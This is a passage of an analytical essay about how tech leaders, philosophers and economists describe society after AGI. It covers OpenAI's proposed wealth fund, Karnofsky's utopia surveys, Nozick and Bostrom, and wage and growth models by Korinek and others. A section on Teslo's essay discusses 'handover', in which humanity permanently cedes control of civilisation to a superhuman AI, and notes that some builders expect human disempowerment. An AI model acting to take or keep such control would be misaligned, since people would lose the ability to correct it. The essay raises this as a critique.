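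His reasons don't prove that mass unemployment will follow, but they show that anyone who draws a conclusion from the comparison has to say which features of the two cases are alike and what timescale the conclusion covers. The New Deal began in 1933, more than a century after the first American textile mills opened, and a reassurance that covers a century may be little use to someone who loses a job at 45.

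Technology leaders also tend to promise that ordinary relationships and pleasures will survive. Altman writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and "swim in lakes". Amodei describes his own enjoyment of video games, swimming and talking to friends, and argues that such things keep their value even if an AI system could do everything better. This is a sensible reply to the fear that life without economically useful work must be meaningless, because people rarely enjoy an activity less for not being the best in the world at it.

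Altman's prediction that people will still love their families and swim in lakes rules out very few kinds of society. People did both in 1830 and in 1930, in free countries and under dictators, whether they were rich or poor. The prediction doesn't specify whether a family has an income or whether the lake is private. It does rule out the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, and critics dispute it on that point. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objects that Altman tries to convince readers everything will be fine when by default it won't be. On that view, the prediction about lakes is the boldest claim in Altman's essay, and he offers little evidence for it.

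Altman also often describes benefits without saying who will provide them. He writes that intelligence and energy will "become wildly abundant" and that "we'll all get better stuff". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but writes that the world will be rich enough to "seriously entertain new policy ideas", without naming an idea or a government that might adopt one. Amodei is sometimes similarly vague, as when he writes that "all of us" must work for his dream scenario for growth without saying what any particular official, such as a finance minister, should do.

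OpenAI's plan is more concrete because it has actors and mechanisms. According to Particle.news, it would seed a national wealth fund partly with money from AI companies, pay the returns directly to Americans, and shift taxation from payrolls to corporate income and capital gains. It also explores taxes on automated labour. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposes fast-response safety-net programmes. The size of the fund remains open, though, and that determines whether it would change anyone's life.

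If such a fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need $8.5 trillion to give each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year. OpenAI was worth about $852 billion when it published the plan. If its shareholders had given the fund every share they owned, the fund could have paid each person about $100 a year at the same rate. OpenAI's description therefore fits both a fund that leaves the typical household's income almost unchanged and one that owns much of the economy and replaces most wages.

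### Why the descriptions stay vague

Many critics suspect commercial motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI published its plan while it faced growing competition, pressure from an upcoming stock-market listing and the need to live up to its own hype. The economist Lucia Velasco makes the point more mildly in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, calling OpenAI one of the least neutral parties in the discussion. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, reads Altman's title as part of an effort to persuade people that the change will be manageable and even mundane.

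Companies' financial interests could explain why the texts are precise about some things and vague about others, though a motive alone doesn't prove this. Specific claims about what AI will do help companies sell it and attract investors. Specific claims about who will pay for a wealth fund could cost a company money, and voters could later hold the company to them. A vague promise to share the gains avoids both risks.

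Amodei's warnings fit this explanation less well. He predicts that his industry's product will destroy jobs, asks for higher taxes that might target AI companies, and lists those companies among the possible threats to democracy. A cynic can answer that such warnings also advertise the product's immense power, and Quartz notes that Amodei speaks from a podium "built out of venture capital". But that answer would explain praise just as well as warnings, so it can't be tested against what he writes. The Searchlight Institute takes a more useful position in *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. It assumes that OpenAI is acting partly from self-interest, finds a solid basis of redistributive ideas in a "very general" framework, and wants lawmakers to hold the company to those ideas.

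A simpler explanation is that the leaders don't know how to share the gains, and they have more or less admitted it. In 2024 Amodei wrote that the brevity of his section on work reflected "a lack of clear answers". He expected the present economic system to stop making sense eventually and to be replaced by something nobody had yet envisioned well. He mentioned a large basic income, which he thought could be only a small part of the answer. He also mentioned an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people for reasons ultimately derived from human values, and "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency from a science-fiction novel.

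Amodei wrote more about this two years later, as he had hoped to, in a 2026 essay that proposes further remedies: better data on job losses, companies that use AI to do more instead of cutting staff, firms that keep paying people whose work no longer earns anything, philanthropy, and progressive taxation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. But Amodei describes all of these measures as ways to gain time, and hopes that AI itself will by then help people restructure markets. The essay describes the transition in much more detail than his earlier one, but adds little about the society that would follow.

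Altman may not have thought much about the world after AGI until recently. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that for the first time in more than a decade he had been thinking about "what is the next thing". Fortune took him to mean what comes after superintelligent AI, though he could also have meant his own next project.

The companies prefer to explain their vagueness by uncertainty. Gizmodo called OpenAI's plan vague and quoted the company's statement that "no one knows exactly how this transition will unfold". This is true, and Amodei's method gives reasons why politics is harder to foresee than medicine. But uncertain forecasters can still give a range, a probability or a condition. Amodei was uncertain about jobs and still wrote "half" and "1–5 years". Uncertainty also does little to explain why proposals are vague. OpenAI could suggest what share of an AI company's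 stock should go into a public fund without knowing what American output will be in 2040.

One way to separate honest uncertainty from commercial caution is to look at matters the leaders control. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a specific commitment by named people that required no forecast. OpenAI's proposal that AI companies should help seed the fund also concerns the companies' own money, but it gives no comparable figure. OpenAI could have named one without forecasting anything, so the omission may reflect commercial caution or a wish to negotiate with the government first.

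Amodei gives four reasons for having said little about the benefits of AI before 2024. He thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended more on what people did. He worried that companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists, and thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book". He disliked leaders who speak like prophets leading people to salvation. And he wanted to avoid the tone of science fiction, which he thinks makes people take the subject less seriously.

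These reasons better explain why leaders would say nothing about the future than why they would describe it vaguely. Once a leader has decided to describe it, giving an amount and a date makes the description sound less like propaganda, and Amodei argues that a concrete vision advances discussion more than a hedged and abstract one. The worry about sounding like science fiction may still explain some omissions. Amodei leaves out mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into software, although he considers it almost certainly possible in principle. He also says the obstacles probably put it beyond the ten years he describes.

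The dislike of prophets suggests a good reason for AI companies to avoid giving details. If the head of one published an exact plan for everyone's income, they would seem to be claiming a right to decide it. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* already expresses regret that politicians have left thinking about a new social contract to technology companies, although it finds OpenAI's plan more comprehensive than anything public institutions have produced. OpenAI presents its ideas as a starting point from which people can choose "through the democratic process".

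Voters can't choose between a fund that pays $100 a year and one that pays $30,000 if both have the same name. A company that wanted to leave the decision to voters could publish several versions of the fund, stating what each would cost and who would pay for it. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by asking for responses, of which it received more than 400, and by offering research grants of up to $100,000 for work on these and related ideas. Researchers who take up the offer will find it easier to calculate the taxes than to decide what a good life without much work would consist of, which people outside the AI industry have also found hard to describe.

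## Why good societies and daily life are hard to describe

Anyone who describes a good society after AGI faces two separate problems. There may be no evidence about what will happen, and readers may not want to live in the society described. Almost everyone would welcome a world exactly like today's except without cancer, but its appeal is no reason to expect it. Better evidence about AI can make a forecast more reliable, but it can't make readers like the forecast, and an accurate one may appal them. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, suspects that most people a thousand years ago would have taken a description of today's world for a horrible dystopia.

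Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked for social scientists who study how a much richer and more advanced society might work. The only relevant field he found was utopian studies, which is rooted in literary criticism. According to *Positive visions for AI*, hopeful visions have also become rarer among people who work on AI safety, partly because many focus on preventing extinction and partly because those who work on policy don't want to look weird. Neither reason has much to do with whether a good future can be described.

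### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day on average, can choose a new workplace every morning, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Karnofsky thinks each of these sounds like an improvement for most people. But when he pictures the whole, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain. More detail makes the picture worse, because the community raises children together, treats personal thanks as taboo, and has counsellors who supervise how members follow its code of behaviour.

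He gives three reasons why detailed utopias put readers off. They sound dull, because people get much of their satisfaction from difficulties, and many friendships depend on shared trouble or on jokes at somebody's expense. They sound homogeneous, because a specific picture shows one way of life, which only a small part of the population would choose. When everyone lives that way, the society starts to look totalitarian. They sound alien, because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so an invented world always seems to lack something.

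All three reasons would apply even to a perfectly accurate description, so they are not evidence that the future is unknowable. They also do not show that a society would be bad to live in, though a reader's discomfort can sometimes reveal a real fault. The French socialist Étienne Cabet wrote a novel about a strictly regimented communist society, and in 1849 he founded a community in Illinois on the same model. A reader who had found the novel oppressive would have been right about the community too. According to Infobae's *La historia de las utopías en la ficción* (2026), within a few years its members were collecting possessions, hunting, smoking and drinking. Cabet responded with stricter rules and demanded to be president for four years at a time instead of one.

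An appealing description can also hide a serious wrong. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome* describes a "common-sense utopia" that most people would happily accept, and argues that it might still contain a moral catastrophe its inhabitants don't notice. It compares this to the present, when people enjoy great material abundance and keep tens of billions of animals a year in factory farms. Someone could describe a modern city in attractive and truthful detail without mentioning the farms.

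### What several hundred people liked

Karnofsky tested some of this by collecting the most appealing utopias he could find, writing some himself, and asking several hundred people online to rate them on a five-point scale. None reached an average of 4. Single features did much better. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all scored 4.5 or more.

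Most readers may reject a utopia even if each of its details puts off only a few of them. If each detail puts off one reader in ten, independently of the others, only about 35% of readers will accept all the details in a utopia with ten, and about 12% will accept all the details in one with twenty.

The averages don't show how much respondents disagreed. A utopia scores 3.5 if half the respondents give it a 3 and half a 4, but also if half give it a 2 and half a 5. The first split would mean that nobody cares much for it. With the second, many people would gladly live there, and the difficulty would be asking everyone to live in the same place.

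The best-scoring description was about freedom. People in it can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life, and can buy or sell anything. This surprised Karnofsky, because his respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia he had written around government did very badly. But everyone in the winning description can also afford whatever they want, has strong friendships and feels happy, so its score doesn't show how much respondents liked the freedom itself.

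Karnofsky concludes that anyone describing a utopia faces a dilemma. They can describe it abstractly, as a place where people choose for themselves, but readers can't picture that and don't find it compelling. Or they can describe how people live, but that risks sounding dull, homogeneous and alien.

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky deals with this difficulty by offering a range of worlds. The most conservative is the present without things nearly everyone considers bad, such as cancer, hunger and violence. In the most radical, everyone is in a state of constant, maximum pleasure, an idea that repels many people. Between them are a world of ambitious art and games that keeps most of today's social life, and a similar one in which people have also learned to suffer much less from envy and failure.

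Karnofsky then imagines a waiting room with a door to each of these four worlds. People choose a door and a rule for reconsidering, such as returning automatically after ten years, and anyone may design another world and add it to the list. He finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, but not any of the four worlds on its own.

The waiting room reduces the homogeneity, but it relies on each person choosing a good life alone. If someone's husband chooses constant pleasure and their daughter chooses a world like today's, that person can't live with both. Many people would care more about living with their family than about anything behind the doors.

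### Communities, trajectories and conditions

The American philosopher Robert Nozick had a similar idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described the rules of a society and left its members' lives open. In his proposal, a minimal state protects people's rights and enforces contracts. Within it, people may found communities on any principles they like, as long as nobody has to join or stay.

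Nozick separately questioned whether one utopia could appeal to everyone and whether anyone knows enough to design it. He listed several dozen people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. If not, any single utopia will be unappealing to someone, however well its designers understand the world. He also imagined cavemen sitting down together to work out the best possible society for all time, and asked whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. The cavemen might agree completely about what they want and still fail because they know too little about what is possible.

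Nozick's framework is hard to picture, but it can be precise. Suppose a country adopted the rule that any adult may leave any community within thirty days and take their property along. An inspector could check whether communities obeyed it. The rule would exclude a great deal, including any community that locks its members in, but it wouldn't describe what people do on an ordinary day.

AGI would create a problem for the framework. Nozick expected communities to compete for members because each member contributes something to the others. If machines do all the productive work, a newcomer without savings may be good company but adds nothing to output. The right to leave is little use to someone no other community will admit. A government could give everyone an income or a share of the machines, but Nozick's minimal state is not allowed to tax some people to provide for others.

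Nick Bostrom has approached the dilemma in two very different ways. His *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a letter to the reader from a possible future self, and it describes almost nothing about society. The future self reminds the reader of the best moments of their life, claims that life in utopia is far better, and admits that words can't convey how. The future self knows and loves this future but can't describe it to someone with an ordinary human mind. The claim may be true, but it also protects the vision from criticism, since a defender can tell any unmoved reader that they lack the necessary experience.

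In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom addresses dullness. He supposes that technology has solved every practical problem, and asks what people would still have reason to do. Losing paid work is the easier part, because people could spend their time exercising, shopping or bringing up their children. But they might have less reason to exercise if a pill kept them as fit as running does, or to raise their children themselves if a robot were a better parent. Engineers might also remove the feeling of boredom from the brain, but that would leave the philosophical question of whether a life can be too dull even if the person living it never feels bored.

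Part of Bostrom's answer is that people could adopt artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, accepts a rule against carrying the ball to the hole, which makes the effort of hitting it there necessary. This answers the complaint that nobody would have anything to do, but it leaves open whether a whole life of adopted goals would satisfy people who now feel needed. Because the argument concerns what would be valuable if all practical problems were solved, it doesn't depend on a forecast, but it also reveals little about a society in which AI has solved only some of them.

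The Independent reports that Bostrom ends by asking for the "optimal trajectory" instead of the optimal state. Other writers also argue against aiming for a final state. Kelly (2026), in *Protopia*, argues that a utopia would soon become boring and that one person's utopia is another's prison. He prefers small improvements, each of which will bring some new problems. SJ Beard, in Existential Hope's *Can you build a great future by just being a good person?*, warns that aiming at a "happy ever after" could be dangerous, and suggests that each generation should try to make things a bit better.

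Karnofsky also expects a good society to come from many small decisions, which he says is why radical utopias seem alien. Someone from three centuries ago would be horrified by much of modern life, but might have accepted it after living through the changes one at a time. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) began his Google DeepMind talk, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, with the related puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose planks people replace until it is unclear whether it is still the same ship.

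Whether or not gradual change is appealing, it lets people try something, see what it does and stop. They need much less foresight than someone who designs a whole society in advance. But if AI compressed a century of change into a decade, as Amodei thinks possible, people would have far less time to notice a mistake before the next change arrived.

In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) is less willing to give up on utopia. He argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and that people also need visions of a better society. He recommends a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope", mindful of the turmoil of the twentieth century, and considers how AGI could help create the conditions for human flourishing.

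The word "conditions" suggests a way to avoid both sides of Karnofsky's dilemma. Clean water and free time are useful to both a monk and a racing driver, so a government can promise them without choosing anyone's way of life. The high scores for single features in Karnofsky's survey suggest that many people would agree on a list of such conditions. A condition can also have an amount and a date. For example, a government could promise that by 2040 every adult will have at least forty hours a week free from paid work, housework and care.

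However, these conditions can conflict. If patients insist on human nurses, somebody has to work the night shift, which makes the forty free hours harder to guarantee. People who agree on the list can still disagree about which condition should take priority, because they have different ideas of a good life.

### One ordinary life, detail by detail

Karnofsky's world of art and games is more specific than most visions, so we can ask where each part of it would come from. He tells readers to assume whatever wealth, technology and policy improvements it needs, and doesn't present it as a forecast or as the result of AI alone. The table sorts its details by a judgement of what they would mainly depend on if machine intelligence became very cheap.

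| Detail | What it mainly depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People play elaborate games in virtual worlds | Cheap machine intelligence | Much of the cost today is design and programming |
| A "song" lets a listener live through fifty years of a fictional life | Technology that doesn't exist yet | It requires control over what a mind experiences and remembers |
| Violence does no permanent damage | Technology that doesn't exist yet | It requires extraordinary medicine or simulated bodies |
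| Everyone gets food and medical care without having to work | A political decision | AI may make this cheap, but somebody has to grant it |
| Nobody can physically force anyone else to do anything | A political decision | Somebody has to enforce the rule |
| People can't trade away their last resources | A political decision | The law has to cancel some voluntary deals |
| People who make popular works become richer | A political decision | Taxes could remove the difference |
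| Ambitious people devote themselves to art, games and science | Karnofsky's taste | Another writer might have chosen gardening or prayer |
| Creators need other people to handle publicity, finances and repairs | A preference for human work | Machines could do most of this |
| People envy one another, and some fail in their careers | Karnofsky's taste | He keeps these features so that the world won't seem too strange |

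Only the games follow fairly directly from cheap machine intelligence, and the most lifelike versions would need better equipment as well as better software.

The detail about careers conflicts with the premise. In the sketch, a creator who can't interest anyone in helping has to handle the publicity alone. In a society with AGI, the creator would ask a machine to do it. Human jobs might survive where customers care who does the work. People still pay to watch the best human chess players, nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion. This is decent evidence that people will still want human performers, but little evidence that anyone will want a human bookkeeper. Yet the sketch relies on a wide variety of careers to reassure readers that they could keep a life much like their own.

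Karnofsky had a good reason to include jealousy and disappointment, since the picture would be dull without them, but that doesn't make them more likely. In his slightly more radical world, meditation and similar practices remove much of the envy, and neither sketch indicates which version people would end up with.

Four of the ten details in the sketch depend on political decisions, and Karnofsky doesn't say who would make them. He writes that nobody would rely on a government or a company to be comfortable, healthy and autonomous. But a guaranteed living and a ban on force both need an enforcer, and everyone would rely on that enforcer. He also doesn't say how much the guaranteed living would be. It could resemble a modest pension at $20,000 a year or inherited wealth at $200,000. The only definite quantities in the sketch are ages and years in the fictional life that makes up the "song".

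### Who would decide

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) is mainly about who decides humanity's future. The writer Ruxandra Teslo published the essay in November 2026, three weeks after moving to San Francisco, where she found that even people who hoped for a good outcome often expected humanity to lose control of its future. She objects above all to "handover", in which people entrust the direction of civilisation to a benevolent AI that keeps them comfortable. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

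A man who builds AI at one of the large companies told Teslo that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Teslo takes such views seriously, but notes that people close to a technology are not especially good at predicting its effect on society.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five versions of handover from the debate, with names such as "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo concentrates on the "God" version, which she understands the blogger Scott Alexander to favour. In it, people would first become convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values they wanted, and would then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

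Part of Teslo's objection is to the future itself, so a better description can't answer it. If an AI has permanent authority over everyone, people can't change their society's direction, even if a novelist gives them happy families and interesting careers. A vote every ten years on whether to dismiss the AI would answer much of the objection, but it would also make this a different kind of society, because the handover would no longer be permanent.

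The existing descriptions also have gaps. Teslo complains that concrete accounts of handover are hard to find, although she considers the scenario *AI 2040* the most concrete so far. She adds that hardly anyone has a satisfying answer to how people would stay useful to one another. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture at Harvard, similarly complains that the technology industry has plenty of positive visions of machines but no positive vision of institutions. Visions of flying cars and fusion power leave open whether people elect a parliament or live under an AI that nobody can remove.

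Faster, Please's *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes, for example, Demis Hassabis's prediction that the future will be like Iain Banks's Culture novels, with asteroid mining, nuclear fusion and fuel from seawater. These are all sources of supply, and Hassabis may have had only the novels' abundance in mind. But in the novels, vastly superhuman machines called Minds also run almost everything, while people live in comfort and do much as they please. Taken literally, his comparison describes something close to the handover that Teslo fears.

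Her objection applies to some optimistic visions more than others. Nozick's communities govern themselves, and Parekh would rather have billions of AI systems working for eight billion people than one system in charge. But even a world without a ruling AI could end up with little human control. The Harvard lecture describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems negotiate, invest and manufacture better than people do. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. The same may happen throughout the economy without anyone choosing it.

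People who ask an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit would be deliberately letting superhuman minds make the decisions that matter, which is the condition behind Vinge's event-horizon claim. They could describe the handover in detail, but hardly anything after it.

A description of self-government can be quite concrete. Suppose someone writes that in 2045 the citizens of a country will elect an assembly every four years, that the assembly can shut down any AI system that runs a public service, and that it has done so at least once. Anyone could check this in 2045, and if it were true, it would show that people still had some control. But the description would leave out most of daily life, because the assembly could raise the guaranteed income, shorten the working week or ban the virtual games. When voters have more power over such choices, a writer in 2026 can predict less about how they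 will live.

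## What economic theory can specify

Economists can describe some of what AI may change without deciding what a good life is. They start with numbers, such as how many tasks AI can do and how often people use it, and work out what these imply for output, wages and jobs. The results can be very precise, but they cover only the parts of life that affect wages and output, and their accuracy depends on the assumptions.

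### From tasks to national income

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, treat the American economy as a huge number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. In their model, firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. They divide workers into two groups, and AI affects only the "cognitive" group, the roughly 62% of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The other group includes electricians, cleaners and lorry drivers.

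Five numbers for 2030 describe what AI does in each scenario. The shares in the first two rows weight each task by the wages people earned for it before AI.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that people actually do with AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each, as a logarithm (*a*) | 0.30 (35%) | 0.45 (57%) | 0.80 (123%) |
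| Share of AI's tasks done without a worker (*ψ*) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated (*ρ*) | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Two more numbers describe how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation and how quickly growing firms advertise jobs. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those. These estimates draw on records of how people use Anthropic's own model, Claude, and on a Census Bureau survey of firms, but the figures for 2030 are assumptions.

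The substantial scenario can be worked out roughly by hand. People use AI for *m* × *d* = 0.30 × 0.40, or 12% of human tasks. A saving on a task matters to the whole economy in proportion to how much of total spending goes on it, and workers receive 60% of national income. So productivity rises by about

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a* = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or 3%. National output, or GDP, rises by 8.3%, because AI also makes machines and data centres more profitable and investors build more of them. The stock of capital ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns 40% of income, so this adds roughly another five points.

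The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, changes by approximately

−(1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* + (1 − *σ*)*ψmda* − (1 − *σ*)(0.4/0.6)*Δr*.

The first term is the pay that moves to machines when they take over tasks, less the pay for newly created human tasks. Here it is −0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12, or −6.75%. In the second term, *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one kind of task with another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, meaning not easily, so when machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the tasks that still need a worker. This adds back about 2%. In the last term, *Δr* is the rise of about 4.5% in the cost of renting capital, which takes away another 1.5%.

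In total, the labour share falls by about 6.2%, from 60% of income to about 56.3% (56.1% in the exact solution). Output per worker rises by about 8% but the workers' share of it falls by about 6%, so the average wage is only about 2% higher than it would have been without AI.

### Three economies in 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
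| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

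These are unusually concrete conditional forecasts. Each has a subject, a measure, an amount, a date and conditions that people can largely check. Korinek and colleagues stress that the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. They write that none of the three can be ruled out today, and that data from the next few years will show which one the economy is in.

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by a third but the labour share falls by a quarter, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Builders and carers gain about as much as office workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the office workers' income.

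Some of these results depend heavily on numbers that aren't about AI, so even complete knowledge of the AI of 2030 wouldn't be enough to predict them. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply rose by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI, and if investors supplied any amount at the old price, the average wage would be 30.1% higher. The speed at which pay adjusts matters just as much to cognitive workers. With fully flexible pay, their wage falls by 42% and hardly anyone is out of work. With very rigid pay, 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed, while those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI.

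Korinek and colleagues leave out government policy, financial crises, catastrophes and the fall in spending when people lose their jobs. Their model also omits voting, although unemployment in the extreme scenario rises by about eight percentage points, four times the increase at which Andrew Hall expects a populist backlash.

The division into two kinds of worker is also crude. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page for general readers, suggests that displaced programmers might become electricians or nurses. But the paper counts as cognitive workers everyone in the official category of healthcare practitioners, which includes registered nurses. According to the same page, economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

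The model's most serious omission for describing a society after AGI is robots, which are largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect about 80% of cognitive work and people use it for about half, while people still do everything else, including all physical work. The model describes the approach to AGI in detail but ends at about the point where a post-AGI society would begin.

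### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports probabilities collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, then did so again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Rapid progress meant that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots able to help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance.

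The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050. Incomes are after inflation.

| Measure | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
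| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even if machines outdo people at most kinds of work, the median economist expects growth like in the 1950s and 1960s. People who work on AI expect 5.3% growth under the same conditions. Both groups would find a household income of $175,000 by 2040 far too optimistic.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which has less capable machines and far more growth. Part of the gap arises because the 15.4% is growth over a single year, whereas the economists forecast five-year averages. But growth in the extreme scenario still averages about 7% a year over the six years from 2024, compared with the 3.3% that economists expect for 2025 to 2029 if progress is rapid. The economists explained that new technologies take decades to spread, and that shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population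 and trade wars would hold growth back.

Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, though. Assuming rapid progress, the economists expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours by 2030, which isn't far from the 30% of human tasks in the extreme scenario. The measures differ, but the economists evidently expect each use of AI to add much less to output than that scenario does.

Karger and colleagues tested whether forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy. About 79% of the total variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each economist's uncertainty about what would happen within a given AI scenario. Another 16% came from economists expecting different growth from the same scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about which scenario was coming. They conclude that the dispute is mainly about economics. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued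 in 2025 that it was about AI.

That conclusion is less secure than the percentages make it seem. Two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may have quite different machines in mind, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small. Another weakness is that only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted, about 3%, finished the survey. They also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical data the survey showed them. The survey is decent evidence of what economists currently believe, but weaker evidence about a world with such machines, since no economist has studied one.

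### From 0.07 to 30 points a year

Published estimates vary much more than those in the survey. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, and the lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07. The other two are 18 and 30. After ten years, Acemoglu's figure would make the economy less than 1% larger than it would otherwise be. An economy that grew by 30% a year for ten years would be about fourteen times its original size.

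The estimates differ partly because they measure different quantities. Acemoglu estimates productivity, which leaves out the extra capital that investors build in response. In the substantial scenario, that capital accounted for more than half of the rise in GDP. Others estimate output per worker, productivity in Europe, or world output.

A larger part comes from how much work AI takes over, the question that opens AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate known for scepticism about AI, assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumes that automation cuts labour costs by 27% on each of these tasks. Korinek and colleagues, economists working with Anthropic, use much the same arithmetic. With his numbers, their formula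 gives 0.6 × 0.046 × 0.27, or about 0.75%, very close to his own result of 0.71% over the decade. Their modest scenario has almost the same inputs and a productivity gain of 0.7%, but reaches it by 2030.

Cheap AI in some tasks is not enough to support estimates of 18 or 30 points, because the remaining tasks become bottlenecks. Suppose that AI made a fraction *x* of all tasks, measured by spending, completely free, and that the cost of the others stayed the same. With *σ* at 0.5, average prices would fall to (1 − *x*)² of their old level. If half of all tasks became free, people could afford four times as much as before, but this gain would happen only once. If 90% became free, they could afford a hundred times as much. The gain grows without limit only as the last human tasks disappear, so a forecaster's assumptions about the final few per cent of tasks matter more than those about the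 first half.

The estimate of about 18% annual growth comes from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do every task within twenty years. Wages in the model fall by about 85%, because once a machine can do any job, nobody will pay a worker more than the machine costs. In Korinek's 2026 paper, by contrast, average wages rise in all three scenarios, mainly because there is always work that AI can't do.

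GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, gives the highest estimate. It also assumes that society invests whatever would maximise its long-run welfare. By that standard, society should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Five of the largest technology companies had total capital spending of about $450 billion that year, according to an Epoch estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said that he doesn't personally predict growth of 30% within ten years.

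Economists also disagree about whether AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model. In their extreme scenario, a faster flow of new ideas adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, which they say is probably a lower bound. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has to add it to the model by raising the assumed productivity gain. The model then gives the consequences of an explosion but no evidence about whether one will happen.

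### A society of copied minds

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 debate about Vinge, described much more than wages and output. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) derives a whole society from one technology. He assumes that, before anyone builds human-level AI by another route, engineers learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy, an emulation or "em", remembers the original person's life and can do the same job in a virtual office or a robot body.

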